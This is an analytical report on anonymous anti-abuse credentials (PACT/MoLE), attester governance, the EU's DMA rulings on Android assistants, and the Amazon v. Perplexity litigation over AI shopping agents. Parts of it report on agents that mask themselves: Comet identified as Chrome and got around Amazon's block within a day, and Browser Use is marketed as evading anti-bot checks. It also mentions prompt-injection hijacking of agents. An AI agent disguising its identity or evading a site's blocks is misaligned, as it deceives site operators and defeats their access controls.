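Even when the Anchor is hidden, other information can reveal it or help identify the visitor. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that a Moderator with only one Anchor does not hide it at all. As with Privacy Pass tokens, timing can link a Credential's issue to its first use, and the visitor's network address and fingerprint remain visible.

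### Progress since June 2026

PACT had been under discussion for half a year when Cloudflare announced it in June 2026. Trouton (2025), of Google, put it on the agenda of the W3C's anti-fraud group in December 2025. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants at the London workshop in May gave top priority to sparing people repeated checks, and that they included AI agents in browsers in this aim, as user agents. They planned to seek wider feedback at a side meeting during the IETF meeting in Vienna. Cloudflare's announcement added Microsoft's Edge and Shopify to the project. A day later, the technology blog rud.is (2026) warned of another "trust oligopoly".

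In July, engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare published the design as IETF drafts under a new name, Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE). *MoLE HTTP Transport* (2026) describes how browsers carry the messages, and two other drafts cover the architecture and the cryptography. The IETF has created a mailing list for the work but not a working group.

The cryptography is far from settled. In *MoLE Protocols*, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) offer two kinds of Endorsement and three kinds of Credential, and say that some may be removed. One kind of Endorsement requires the Anchor to run new software. The other uses Longfellow and works with digital documents that people may already hold, such as mobile driving licences, even if the authority that issued them doesn't participate. Many people could then get an Endorsement quickly, but an Anchor that doesn't participate can't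 control how many Endorsements a person obtains.

The same draft includes a rule similar to the holdback from Web Environment Integrity. When a site asks for a Credential but doesn't require one, browsers should sometimes decline at random, so that sites keep working for visitors who have none. This is weaker than the holdback that Google considered and abandoned, because it doesn't apply when a site requires a Credential. The rule therefore discourages sites from neglecting visitors without Credentials, but doesn't stop a site from deliberately excluding them.

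Rescorla and Barnes rebuilt Anonymous Bot Authentication on MoLE the same month, replacing ARC with ACT. In doing so, they noticed that the marker in MoLE's Longfellow version appears to depend on the document and the time period but not on the Moderator. An agent that used one document at two sites in the same period would show both the same marker, so the sites could recognise the agent. Until someone fixes this, the agent may need a separate Endorsement for each site, which would be difficult for crawlers that visit thousands of sites.

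A larger gap is the lack of feedback on Anchors' mistakes. Mozilla says sites must be able to measure which Anchors vouch for abusers, or they will fall back on a few familiar ones. The July architecture's section on this feedback contains only a note to write it. Quantum computers are another open problem, which Cloudflare's *The post-quantum future of web privacy* (2026) took up in November. Someone could record today's exchanges and later use a quantum computer to work out who the visitors were, so the privacy protection has to withstand quantum computers from the start, while protection against forgery can wait until such a computer exists.

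### What a limit costs an attacker

A cap on each credential stops bulk abuse only if credentials cost more than the abuse earns. If an attacker wants R requests, each credential allows L, and a credential costs *p*, the bill is

cost = (R / L) × p

The prices below are invented. The attacker wants a million requests in a day and buys from the cheapest Anchor that the site accepts.

| Price of a credential | Requests allowed per day | Credentials needed | Cost |
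|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100 | 10,000 | $50,000 |
| $0.10 | 100 | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| $0.10 | 2 | 500,000 | $50,000 |

In the second row, the site has added one cheap Anchor to its list, perhaps a free email service whose accounts sell for ten cents, and changed nothing else. This lowers the attacker's cost by 98%, however many expensive Anchors are also on the list. To bring the cost back up, the site has to cut the allowance to two requests, as in the third row.

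That cut applies to everyone because the site can't tell users with different Anchors apart. It would like to give 100 requests to the newspaper subscriber and two to the holder of a free email account, but different starting balances would reveal the Anchor. Mozilla accepts that the weakest Anchor therefore sets the starting limit for all. Rescorla and Barnes avoid this in their basic version by showing the site which attester vouched for the bot. The site can then set a limit for each attester, but it learns one fact about the bot. When they hide the attester, they also have to use a single limit.

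The trilemma therefore remains, in a milder form. A site can accept more Anchors, keep each one hidden, and still hold visitors to a limit, but each easy-to-get Anchor it adds lowers the limit it can safely start with. Dropping that Anchor lets the site raise the limit again, but shuts out people who have no Anchor that is harder to get.

Mozilla's remedy is to start with a low balance and let it grow with good behaviour. Real visitors might reach a useful allowance after a few visits, but a patient attacker can build one up too. He could buy 10,000 credentials for $1,000, use each one to read two pages a day for ten days, and end up with 10,000 trusted credentials. The remedy therefore depends on how well the site can tell real good behaviour from an imitation, which is already difficult for bot detectors.

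Quick revocation works better against attackers whose abuse the site can detect. If the site notices abuse after 20 requests and refuses to renew the credential, a million requests take 50,000 credentials, and the cost rises to $250,000 at $5 each, or $5,000 at ten cents. Schlesinger and colleagues give the general limit on an abuser's requests as X × E, where X is the number of requests the abuser makes before losing a credential and E is the number of Endorsements the abuser holds. E grows with the number of Anchors the site accepts, because someone with accounts at five of them can start five times.

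A credential may also cost an attacker less than the purchase that qualifies someone for it. A newspaper subscriber who never goes to concerts loses little by renting out her allowance at the ticket seller. If enough subscribers did this, the attacker would pay their rental price instead of the price of a subscription.

Whether these prices deter an attacker depends on how much a request is worth to him. At $5 per 100 requests, each request costs five cents, and at $0.10 it costs a tenth of a cent. A scraper who earns one cent a page would give up at the higher price but make money at the lower one. The scalper is harder to deter. If the seller allows only one order per credential, his 500 orders require 500 credentials, which cost $2,500 at the higher price. But if he resells 1,000 tickets at a profit of $40 each, he makes $40,000. To deter him, the seller would have to require something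 harder to get, such as an account with years of purchases, which many genuine fans don't have.

### Harm within the limit

A limit always permits the first request, which is sometimes the harmful one. An agent that misreads its instructions can buy a non-refundable flight or cancel an insurance policy with one request, well within any allowance. The site can lower the balance afterwards, but this doesn't undo the booking.

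Anonymity makes it harder to find out who was responsible for abuse. The Moderator can't ask the Anchor whose Credential it was, because the Anchor doesn't know. This matters less for a purchase, where the seller usually has a name and a card number, than for a threat posted on a forum that requires no account. The forum can cut off the Credential, but nobody can use it to trace the sender.

Attackers can also spread a harmful pattern across so many credentials that none stands out. A thief who wants to try 10,000 stolen passwords on a shop's login page, with 100 requests per credential, needs only 100 credentials, which cost $500 at the higher price. The shop can't tell from the credentials that one person is making every attempt. Charging heavily for failed logins would raise the thief's costs but also penalize customers who forget their passwords. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that anonymous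 credentials make this kind of attack harder to detect, and they expect sites to keep using network addresses and other existing signals against it.

These credentials also can't show that a customer approved the flight or the cancellation, because the same credential works whether she or her agent presents it. The company would still need the fresh confirmation that Loosemore advises.

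## Who decides which vouching parties websites accept

Before the ticket seller can use Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), it has to decide which Anchors to trust. The other schemes also need a list of trusted devices, issuers or agents' keys. Someone has to write the list, admit newcomers and remove members that vouch for abusers. Each site also has to decide how to treat visitors the list doesn't cover.

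| List | Who writes it | How a newcomer joins | How a member loses its place | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android systems that pass Play Integrity's device test | Google | It passes Google's tests and ships with Google's software | Google revokes a phone's keys or lowers its verdict | Each app's developer decides; Volkswagen turns them away |
| Cloudflare's signed agents | Cloudflare | The operator applies, meets the policy and sends enough traffic | Cloudflare delists an agent whose traffic goes quiet, and relists it when the traffic returns | The site's rules for other bots |
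| PACT's Anchors | Each Moderator | It persuades each Moderator separately | The Moderator stops accepting its Endorsements | A CAPTCHA or a login |

A site that writes its own list of accepted vouching parties can make it very short. When a customer registers a security key, a small device for logging in, the site can learn the key's make, model and batch. *Zero-knowledge attestation* (2019), a post by the browser engineer Adam Langley on the blog ImperialViolet, reports that one significant financial site had already used this information to accept keys from only one vendor.

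### Why newcomers cannot build a record

At the W3C session in September 2023, Google's Philipp Pfeiffenberger asked how a startup could prove it was as reliable as an established issuer. He expected new attesters to struggle to get sites to adopt them. Another participant said the problem had already come up many times.

Suppose that 2% of the visitors with Endorsements from the newspaper turn out to be abusive. A new email provider asks the ticket seller to accept its Endorsements too. The seller thinks there is a 90% chance that the provider is as careful as the newspaper, and a 10% chance that half of its users are bots. The share of abusive visitors it should expect is

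0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

This is more than three times the newspaper's rate, so a seller with enough customers has little reason to take the risk. If other site owners reason the same way, the provider never gets the visits that would show how careful it is.

A trial could show whether a new provider is careful. Among 1,000 visitors, a careful provider would bring about 20 abusers and a careless one about 500. But the seller would bear the whole cost of the trial, while other sites could wait for the result. PACT makes a trial harder because it hides each visitor's Anchor, so the seller would need another tool to count the new provider's abusers separately.

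### Shared rules

Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare suggested borrowing from the CA/Browser Forum to vet attesters. In the Forum, browser makers and certificate authorities agree on common rules. Certificate authorities vouch for websites, and a browser treats a connection as secure only if it trusts the authority behind the site's certificate. Nottingham worried about arbitrary decisions over which attesters to accept, and wanted the vetting to be principled and consistent between browsers.

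With shared rules, the email provider could meet one published set of requirements instead of persuading thousands of sites. Catching a member that breaks the rules would be harder than it is with certificate authorities. A certificate given to the wrong party is evidence that others can examine, but an unlinkable Endorsement leaves no comparable evidence if the email provider endorses a bot. Pfeiffenberger made the related point that an entry procedure does not show how an attester performs over time.

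Browser makers would help write the rules, which also creates a conflict of interest because Apple and Google both make browsers and attest devices. Nick Doty of the Center for Democracy and Technology was more concerned about what attesters attest than about who may attest. His concern matters for open computing because a forum could treat every attester fairly and still let all of them insist on locked devices.

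### Private scoring

Mozilla proposes encrypted statistics that would show how much abuse comes from each Anchor's users. Each browser would send an encrypted record of the Anchor it used, and a system such as Prio would add up the records.

In a simplified version, two separate organisations each run a server, and the two servers together count the email provider's users. Each browser records 1 if it used that provider and 0 if it did not. It splits this number into two random-looking parts that add up to it modulo 11 and sends one part to each server.

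| Visitor | Number to hide | Part for the first server | Part for the second server |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Total modulo 11 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

Neither server's data shows who used the provider, but their totals, 9 and 4, add up to 13. Dividing 13 by 11 leaves a remainder of 2, which is the number of visitors who used it. The seller could run one count for all visitors and another for those it judged abusive, then divide the second by the first to get the share of the provider's users it judged abusive.

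The servers would have to refuse very small counts, because a count for one visitor would reveal that visitor's Anchor, so a new Anchor with few users would wait longer for a score. The browser would also have to prove that its record matches its Endorsement, or an abuser could blame a rival Anchor.

Scoring would help sites remove bad Anchors, but it would not get a new Anchor its first users, because a site has to accept an Anchor before scoring it. If sites published their scores, though, a trial at one site could persuade others to accept the Anchor. Mozilla warns that without scores, cautious sites could create a new kind of gatekeeper.

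### Many competing attesters

Aram Zucker-Scharff of The Washington Post doubted that the newcomer problem needed special governance. He expected that people rejected by a large issuer would turn to an independent one, which would grow as a result. He also thought a site could drop any issuer it had trouble with.

The large issuer refuses abusers as well as honest people. Suppose it turns away 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 are honest owners of unusual phones and 400 are abusers. If an independent issuer accepts them all, 40% of its users are abusers, and sites have good reason to reject it. The independent issuer can succeed only if it separates the two groups better than the large issuer did.

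Zucker-Scharff's more promising suggestion was that attesters would be most useful if each specialised in a field of interest. He thought a small publisher in Indiana might trust The New York Times as readily as the state's driving-licence app. A newspaper knows which of its readers have paid for years, whatever phones they use. But because the weakest Anchor sets the starting limit for everyone, each new Anchor has to be about as hard to exploit as those already on the list.

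### Government identity

A government scheme would start with a record that a startup lacks. Ben Savage of Meta described Singapore's system, in which each person can register only once, so an attacker cannot easily create more identities.

Ben VanderSloot of Mozilla objected that visitors from one country could become worth more to websites than visitors from another. He also feared that sites might require American or EU citizenship. Zucker-Scharff was deeply uncomfortable with the idea that countries might have different resources for attestation. Doty pointed out that some people have no government ID, or do not feel safe disclosing one in connection with what they do online.

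Nottingham suggested that governments could confirm only that someone is a unique person, with the system hiding which government did so. This would stop a site from ranking admitted visitors' credentials by country, although a visitor's network address would often reveal the country anyway. The site or its Moderator would still choose which governments to accept. If it accepted thirty, a citizen of any other country would need another way to gain access.

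W3C's *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials* says that even a perfectly designed credential system creates significant new opportunities for harm to privacy and autonomy. Government identity is also more than most sites need. Kevin Gibbons of the security company F5 gave the example of spam on Reddit, which wants humans to open accounts, but they don't want to use their government IDs to do it.

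### Companies that write the rules and sell the checks

Cloudflare's engineers help write the drafts for Web Bot Auth and PACT, and the company also keeps a list of signed agents and sells bot protection. Balázs Nemethi argues at Agent Community that this makes Cloudflare the arbiter of which agents sites trust. If the widely accepted sign of good behaviour depends on one network's list, new and niche agents start at a disadvantage. He accepts that Cloudflare has sound commercial reasons for its vetting and traffic minimums, which keep the list trustworthy for paying customers. He supports signed requests but wants a neutral directory that no single verifier controls.

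The case against Google covers more layers. Statement's *Google's New Human Test Exploits a De Facto Monopoly* points out that Google provides Android and its background services, runs the reCAPTCHA check, and sells that check to websites. Google is also introducing a check on Android app developers. The European Pirate Party's *EPP Google Android Developer Verification policy paper* (2026) argues that this check effectively ends anonymous distribution of apps through Android's normal installation channels. More than 37 organisations, including EFF and Vivaldi, have asked Google to reconsider. The developer of an independent Android agent would face this check before the agent visited any website.

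The companies' designs and statements partly answer this question by leaving the final choice to others. Google lets each developer decide how to use a Play Integrity verdict. Cloudflare's proposed registry format lets anyone publish a list of agents. In PACT, each site chooses its Moderator and each Moderator chooses its Anchors, which Mozilla says lets a newcomer join without a dominant vendor's agreement. Mozilla also concedes that this cannot reverse the web's existing pressure towards centralisation.

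These choices exist, but some of them would have drawbacks. Suppose a large Moderator serves 10,000 sites, and a visitor's good behaviour across them has raised her allowance from 10 requests to 100. Her Credential works only with that Moderator. If the ticket seller switches to a new one, she and every other customer start again at 10. A small Moderator would also have no record of how visitors behave at the large one's other sites. Sites would therefore have a reason to stay with the largest Moderator even if they disliked its choice of Anchors, so Mozilla's assurance that PACT will not add to lock-in is too optimistic.

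An alternative is to build on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. *AI agents still have a trust problem* (Sine, 2026) promotes the Agent Name Service, a DNS-based standard that the Linux Foundation now hosts. The standard would let others check who operates an agent and whether its ownership or software has changed. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard and sells domain names. A shared directory would make a small agent easier to find and check, but a newly registered name would have no more of a track record than a new Anchor. The software check could also count against users who modify their own agents, because their versions would no longer match the registered one.

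### The dispute over identity wallets

A digital wallet is an app that holds documents such as a mobile driving licence. A website that asks for a licence could also ask which wallet holds it, and refuse any wallet not on its approved list. In October 2025, members of a W3C security mailing list argued about whether standards should allow this.

Tom Jones began the exchange by saying that letting apps handle private data without attestation was a "security nightmare". He cited North American guidelines that require licensing authorities to supply licences only to apps with certain protections. For example, the app must show which data a site wants and whether the site intends to keep it, and must let the holder choose what to share.

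Yasskin (2025), who works at Google, replied that users should insist on these protections but that attestation adds risks. If websites can restrict wallets, new wallets probably won't be able to enter the market. People may have to give up a minority operating system, or install several wallets to satisfy conflicting demands. A site could also insist on a less secure wallet. Yasskin thought most of this harm would occur even if only the licensing authorities could restrict wallets.

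Sporny (2025), chief executive of the credentials company Digital Bazaar, agreed, calling wallet attestation an "anti-pattern" with no place in an open ecosystem and, in many cases, security theatre. Onofri (2025), a W3C staff member, linked the exchange to an issue the digital-credentials group was tracking.

Jones has a point that Yasskin's reply does not fully answer. Most people cannot inspect a wallet, so they may not notice when it shares more than they were told. But a list that protects them from bad wallets also protects existing wallets from competitors. Yasskin's warning carries more weight because his employer makes one of the largest wallets and might be expected to gain from a closed market, whereas Digital Bazaar sells wallet technology and would benefit from an open one.

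The requirement is already law in the EU, where countries are introducing identity wallets that must each carry an attestation from the wallet's provider. Sporny (2026) wrote in February that a company like his could not exist in the European market without a large infusion of cash. He argued in a second message that the EU was accidentally concentrating power in governments and big technology companies.

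The law does not require Google or Apple to do the checking. The European Commission's *EU Digital Wallet and Digital Sovereignty feedback*, an official's letter of August 2026, states that the rules neither mandate nor recommend any particular company's service. A wallet provider could use Android's hardware attestation instead of Google's Play Integrity service. The EU's published wallet app, whose Play Integrity check drew complaints in 2025, is a demonstration app, and no country has to adopt it.

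Waag, a Dutch research organisation, says that the EU's technical framework does recommend Google's check. The letter is better evidence of what the Commission intends, but Waag also reports that the Netherlands and Italy require Play Integrity unconditionally, while Switzerland, which is outside the EU, dropped it over data protection, sovereignty and freedom of choice. A government that adopts Google's check also adopts its list of which systems count as genuine. The documentation for the EU's age-verification app, as quoted by PPC Land, defined a genuine Android system as one that Google had licensed.

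### The EU's decision on Android and rival assistants

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Commission can designate a very large platform as a gatekeeper and require it to open up to competitors. Article 6(7) requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to Android's features. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying what this means for AI assistants, because Google's Gemini could do things on a phone that rival assistants could not.

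The final decision, dated 16 July 2026, covers 11 features. One is screen automation, which lets an assistant operate other apps in a separate virtual window by imitating the user. With this access, the fan's chosen agent could open the ticket seller's app in the background and place her order. Google has until 1 August 2027 to implement nearly all of the measures, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

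The Commission has opened Android but also created another trust list, because Google may restrict five of the features, including screen automation, to assistants that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google must publish the final terms by 1 May 2027, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that Google keeps most of the control over this list. Google, or a certification authority it approves, will assess Google's competitors. Google can also revoke certificates, suspend an assistant when it has consistent evidence of harm to users, and appoint the body that hears appeals. Assistants must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", a condition that is hard for a regulator to test. A month before the decision, the Free Software Foundation Europe's statement *DMA* (2026) had asked for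 precise and enforceable measures.

The analysis also finds a contradiction with an earlier decision about Apple, in which the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper could not decide at its own discretion who benefits from access. A gatekeeper could protect the integrity of its system, but it could not restrict access merely because it distrusted outsiders, and lawmakers had rejected security and data protection as separate justifications. According to the analysis, the more likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in Apple's case.

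### Google's security defence

Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, set out Google's case that it must keep the final say over approval, suspension and revocation, though outside certifiers can advise. They argue that hidden instructions on a web page or in a message can hijack an agent, and that a hijacked agent with deep access to a phone could do severe damage. They add that Google and the phone makers have the data to spot such attacks, and that users hold these companies responsible for the phone's safety. Twelve security specialists, several from firms that test or certify products, signed in support.

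Crofts (2026), in *Google flags security, innovation risks in EU’s AI interoperability case*, notes that Apple has long relied on arguments similar to Google's. Apple filed its own objections to the draft measures in Google's case. Google says in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that phone makers already vet the assistants that get deep access.

The danger of hijacking is a good reason to examine agents before giving them control of other apps, but a weaker reason to let Google make the final decision, because Google's own assistant competes with the ones it would examine. Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that outside certifiers could admit apps without any oversight by Google. Google may not oversee each approval, but according to the Wolters Kluwer analysis, it approves the certifiers and can suspend the apps.

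They also object that the Commission requires that users be able to bypass certification and give restricted powers to any app they choose. Scammers could talk victims into using the bypass, and Schoen's owner override had the same weakness. But for independent agents, the bypass may be the most valuable part of the decision. A hobbyist is unlikely to have the documented security policies that certification requires, but she could use the bypass to run her own agent on her own phone.

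So far the Commission has partly accepted the security defence, allowing certification for five features but not for the other six. Those six include continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, which alarms Kleidermacher and Liderman. Their concern is reasonable, although the Commission says users must consent under the same conditions as for Google's own services.

### Complaints about Play Integrity

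Play Integrity is not among the 11 features. Waag says it clearly violates the DMA because it treats Android systems without a Google licence as a potential risk and favours apps from Google's own store. One GrapheneOS user complained to the Commission and posted the reply as *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*. The officials promised to take the information into account but did not say whether Play Integrity breaks the law.

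There is a plausible legal argument against Play Integrity, which depends on Google Play services. Bruegel's *How will the DMA affect the interoperability of Google Android?* (2023) says the Commission counted those services as part of Android when it designated Google. Article 6(7) of the DMA allows only integrity measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and Android's hardware attestation can recognise other operating systems without Google's licensing conditions. Google could answer that it only reports a verdict, and that banks and car makers decide whom to refuse. It is too strong to call this a "clear violation" until the Commission or a court rules on these points.

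Google's recent penalties in Europe concern other conduct. On 2 July 2026 the EU's highest court upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion over the conditions Google had attached to Android and its apps (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). Three weeks later the Commission imposed fines totalling about $1 billion under the DMA for Google's conduct in Search and the Play Store. In *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*, Rao (2026) reports that Google again raised security concerns, warning of a loophole around its review of apps. The July decision on AI assistants carried no fine because proceedings of that kind do not provide for one (European Commission, 2026).

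In an earlier DMA complaint, five advocacy groups told the Commission in July 2025 that Google had designed Android to hide the option to disable pre-installed apps, according to Euronews' *Google hit with Digital Markets Act complaint over user choice restriction* (2025). That complaint did not involve attestation either. In the United States, the Justice Department's main cases against Google concern search and online advertising.

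## What happens to agents that carry no accepted credential

The hobbyist's agent has no device token, no place on Cloudflare's list of signed agents and no Anchor to vouch for it. When it tries to buy two tickets, the seller can let it in, slow it down, challenge it, refuse it, or sue whoever made it. Wikimedia gives unidentified programs lower request limits. Sites that use Google's Fraud Defense can challenge them. Amazon has refused several agents and gone to court over one.

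Sites seldom publish how often they do each of these things, and a site may admit an agent without knowing it. The University of Bamberg's figures on partly blocked traffic don't separate agents from people. There are better figures on how agents present themselves, which largely determines what a site can do about them.

### How agents present themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) collects what developers have made public about 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browsers and business software.

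| What the public documentation shows | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No stated practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how they reach websites | 16 |
| A stable user-agent string and published network addresses | 7 |
| A user-agent string like Chrome's, sent from a home or local address | 6 |
| Signed requests | 1 |

The first two rows count missing documentation, which is different from concealment. Business software often leaves it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The last row is out of date. ChatGPT's agent was the only one that signed its requests at the time of the study, but Google, Amazon and Meta have since begun to sign some of theirs.

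The six agents that resemble Chrome are the hardest for a site to deal with. Some of the resemblance is innocent, since an agent inside a browser on someone's laptop has a home IP address, and many Chromium-based browsers identify as Chrome. But the makers of one agent, Browser Use, advertise that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

A site that blocks every agent it recognises gives developers a reason to disguise their agents, since a disguised agent can still use the site, for example to buy tickets. Fewer agents then identify themselves, but the total number using the site does not fall.

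Six of the 30 agents come with a statement that their crawlers obey robots.txt, but agents that carry out tasks for users often ignore it. Perplexity, an AI search company, defends this by arguing that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user. Amazon has disputed that comparison for more than a year.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. Perplexity's dispute with Amazon began before Comet. According to Amazon's lawyer (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few of its own Amazon accounts in November 2024. It agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies settled on terms.

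In August 2025, Amazon noticed the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser operating in its store. The browser identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to declare the agent and Perplexity refused, so on 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts. According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released a version that got around the barrier within 24 hours. Amazon sent a formal demand on 31 October and sued in November.

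Kaba based the demand on security and the shopping experience. Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details, and security researchers had shown that attackers could hijack the assistant or lead it to phishing sites. For shoppers, Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and it did not offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves, and it wanted Perplexity to respect whatever Amazon then decided about them.

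Perplexity replied that Comet stores customers' Amazon logins only on their own devices. In the statement quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), the company said Amazon should welcome easier shopping but was more interested in showing people ads and sponsored results. According to FindLaw, Amazon disputed this and said its concern was a degraded shopping experience.

The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an American anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. By this reasoning, the customer's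 permission was not enough because Amazon had refused access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

In April the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), joined by Mozilla and three other organisations, told the appeals court that Chesney had misunderstood the technology. Comet combines an ordinary browser, an assistant inside it, and AI models on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. It keeps the password on the user's device and returns Amazon's cookies, as Chrome and Firefox do. The organisations argued that a law against computer break-ins should not let companies veto the tools people use to reach their websites.

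On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider AI agents under the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which the judges took to mean a person. They held that the assistant is a tool, so it was the user who had accessed Amazon.

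Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the path of the data decided the case. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return directions for navigating Amazon's store. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer.

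The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an agent. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract, and its security concerns unconvincing. They wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology, in a passage quoted by MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then returned to the lower court and filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that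 data from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling was a forecast of who would probably win on the evidence so far, so new evidence about how Comet works could still change the outcome.

### What the ruling means for other agents

The ruling helps the makers of local agents most. A hobbyist whose program runs in users' own browsers has much the same defence as Perplexity. A company whose agent runs in the cloud has a weaker defence because its servers contact the website directly, which Cooley warns could count as access by the company. Cloud agents can also sign their requests most easily, so for now American hacking law gives the most protection to the agents that sites find hardest to identify.

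The ruling shifts some of the risk onto users. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity may still face legal risk. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published the piece, asks in comments on the same page where this leaves Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might pursue instead. He sees drawbacks either way, because people can't research their permission to visit every site, but Amazon had stated its wishes clearly and sites need some legal power against hostile traffic.

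Goldman also recalls a 2007 case close to the ticket example. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through its own network addresses to avoid blocks. If only the user counts as the visitor, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued just the brokers. A court could reconcile the two cases by asking how much the software's maker did to help. RMG would still be liable under that test, but developers would not know in advance how much help is too much.

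Credentials could change the legal position again. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, notes that the US Supreme Court's 2021 *Van Buren* decision treats computer access as a question of whether a gate is up or down. A page that demands a cryptographic credential has a gate, whereas a robots.txt file is only a request, and anyone who bypasses the gate leaves clear evidence. Srinivasan, who wrote before the August ruling, sees this as a way to make existing law work. After that ruling, though, the user may be the one treated as having bypassed the gate, and she might not know that her agent did so.

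### Security or advertising

In September 2026 Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. Users who tried to shop there with it saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the store's conditions. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, but Meta declined. According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' logins, and scraped account data. Meta had already said that Muse keeps logins in secure storage and uses them without seeing them.

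Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compares them to a human assistant, whom a shop would serve like any other customer. A delivery app is a business that lists restaurants and handles their orders. Perplexity's Comet is closer to the assistant because it runs on the customer's computer under the customer's login. Amazon's comparison fits Muse better, since Muse runs on Meta's servers and Meta markets it as a service that can make purchases.

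Amazon has real security grounds. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records several flaws that researchers found in Comet, including one that let text on a web page give the assistant commands, and found no published safety tests specific to Comet. But Amazon also has a large commercial interest. Its advertising brought in $68 billion last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), and an agent that goes straight to the right product bypasses the sponsored ones. Amazon's complaint that agents skip its personalised pages is partly about this advertising.

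Amazon also builds agents. It has a shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested Buy For Me, a feature that buys from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* mentions these alongside Amazon's decision in August 2025 to bar AI bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in its robots.txt file.

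Amazon's security and commercial motives both appear genuine, but the commercial one better explains why identifying itself would not be enough to get an agent back in. If security were the only reason for the block, Amazon should accept an agent that identified itself and passed an outside security test. Amazon has not offered that. It wants agents to identify themselves and also wants the right to refuse those that do. Muse began signing some of its requests three weeks after the block, but under Amazon's stated position, the store can still refuse an agent identified by its signature.

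### Researchers, archivists and disabled people

Rules against undeclared automation also affect noncommercial users such as journalists and researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned the Ninth Circuit that Amazon's reading of the law would chill journalism and research in the public interest (Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026)). The Electronic Frontier Foundation cited ProPublica's 2016 analysis of Amazon's shopping algorithm and a field experiment on racial discrimination in the sharing economy. The company under study may refuse a journalist's or researcher's program no matter what credential it carries, as with Consumer Reports' price checker.

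The August ruling does little to help archivists. It protected Perplexity because each request came from a customer's computer, whereas an archive's crawler usually runs on the archive's own servers. The archive would need the Electronic Frontier Foundation's broader argument that opening pages anyone may read cannot violate the CFAA. That argument would not prevent a site from blocking the crawler.

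Assistive technology such as a screen reader or voice-control program works much as Comet does, reading the page and pressing its buttons for the user. A site that blocks every session in which software seems to be clicking may therefore block someone who cannot use a mouse. If she uses an AI agent because shopping sites are hard for her to navigate, Amazon's pop-up leaves her to navigate the site without it.

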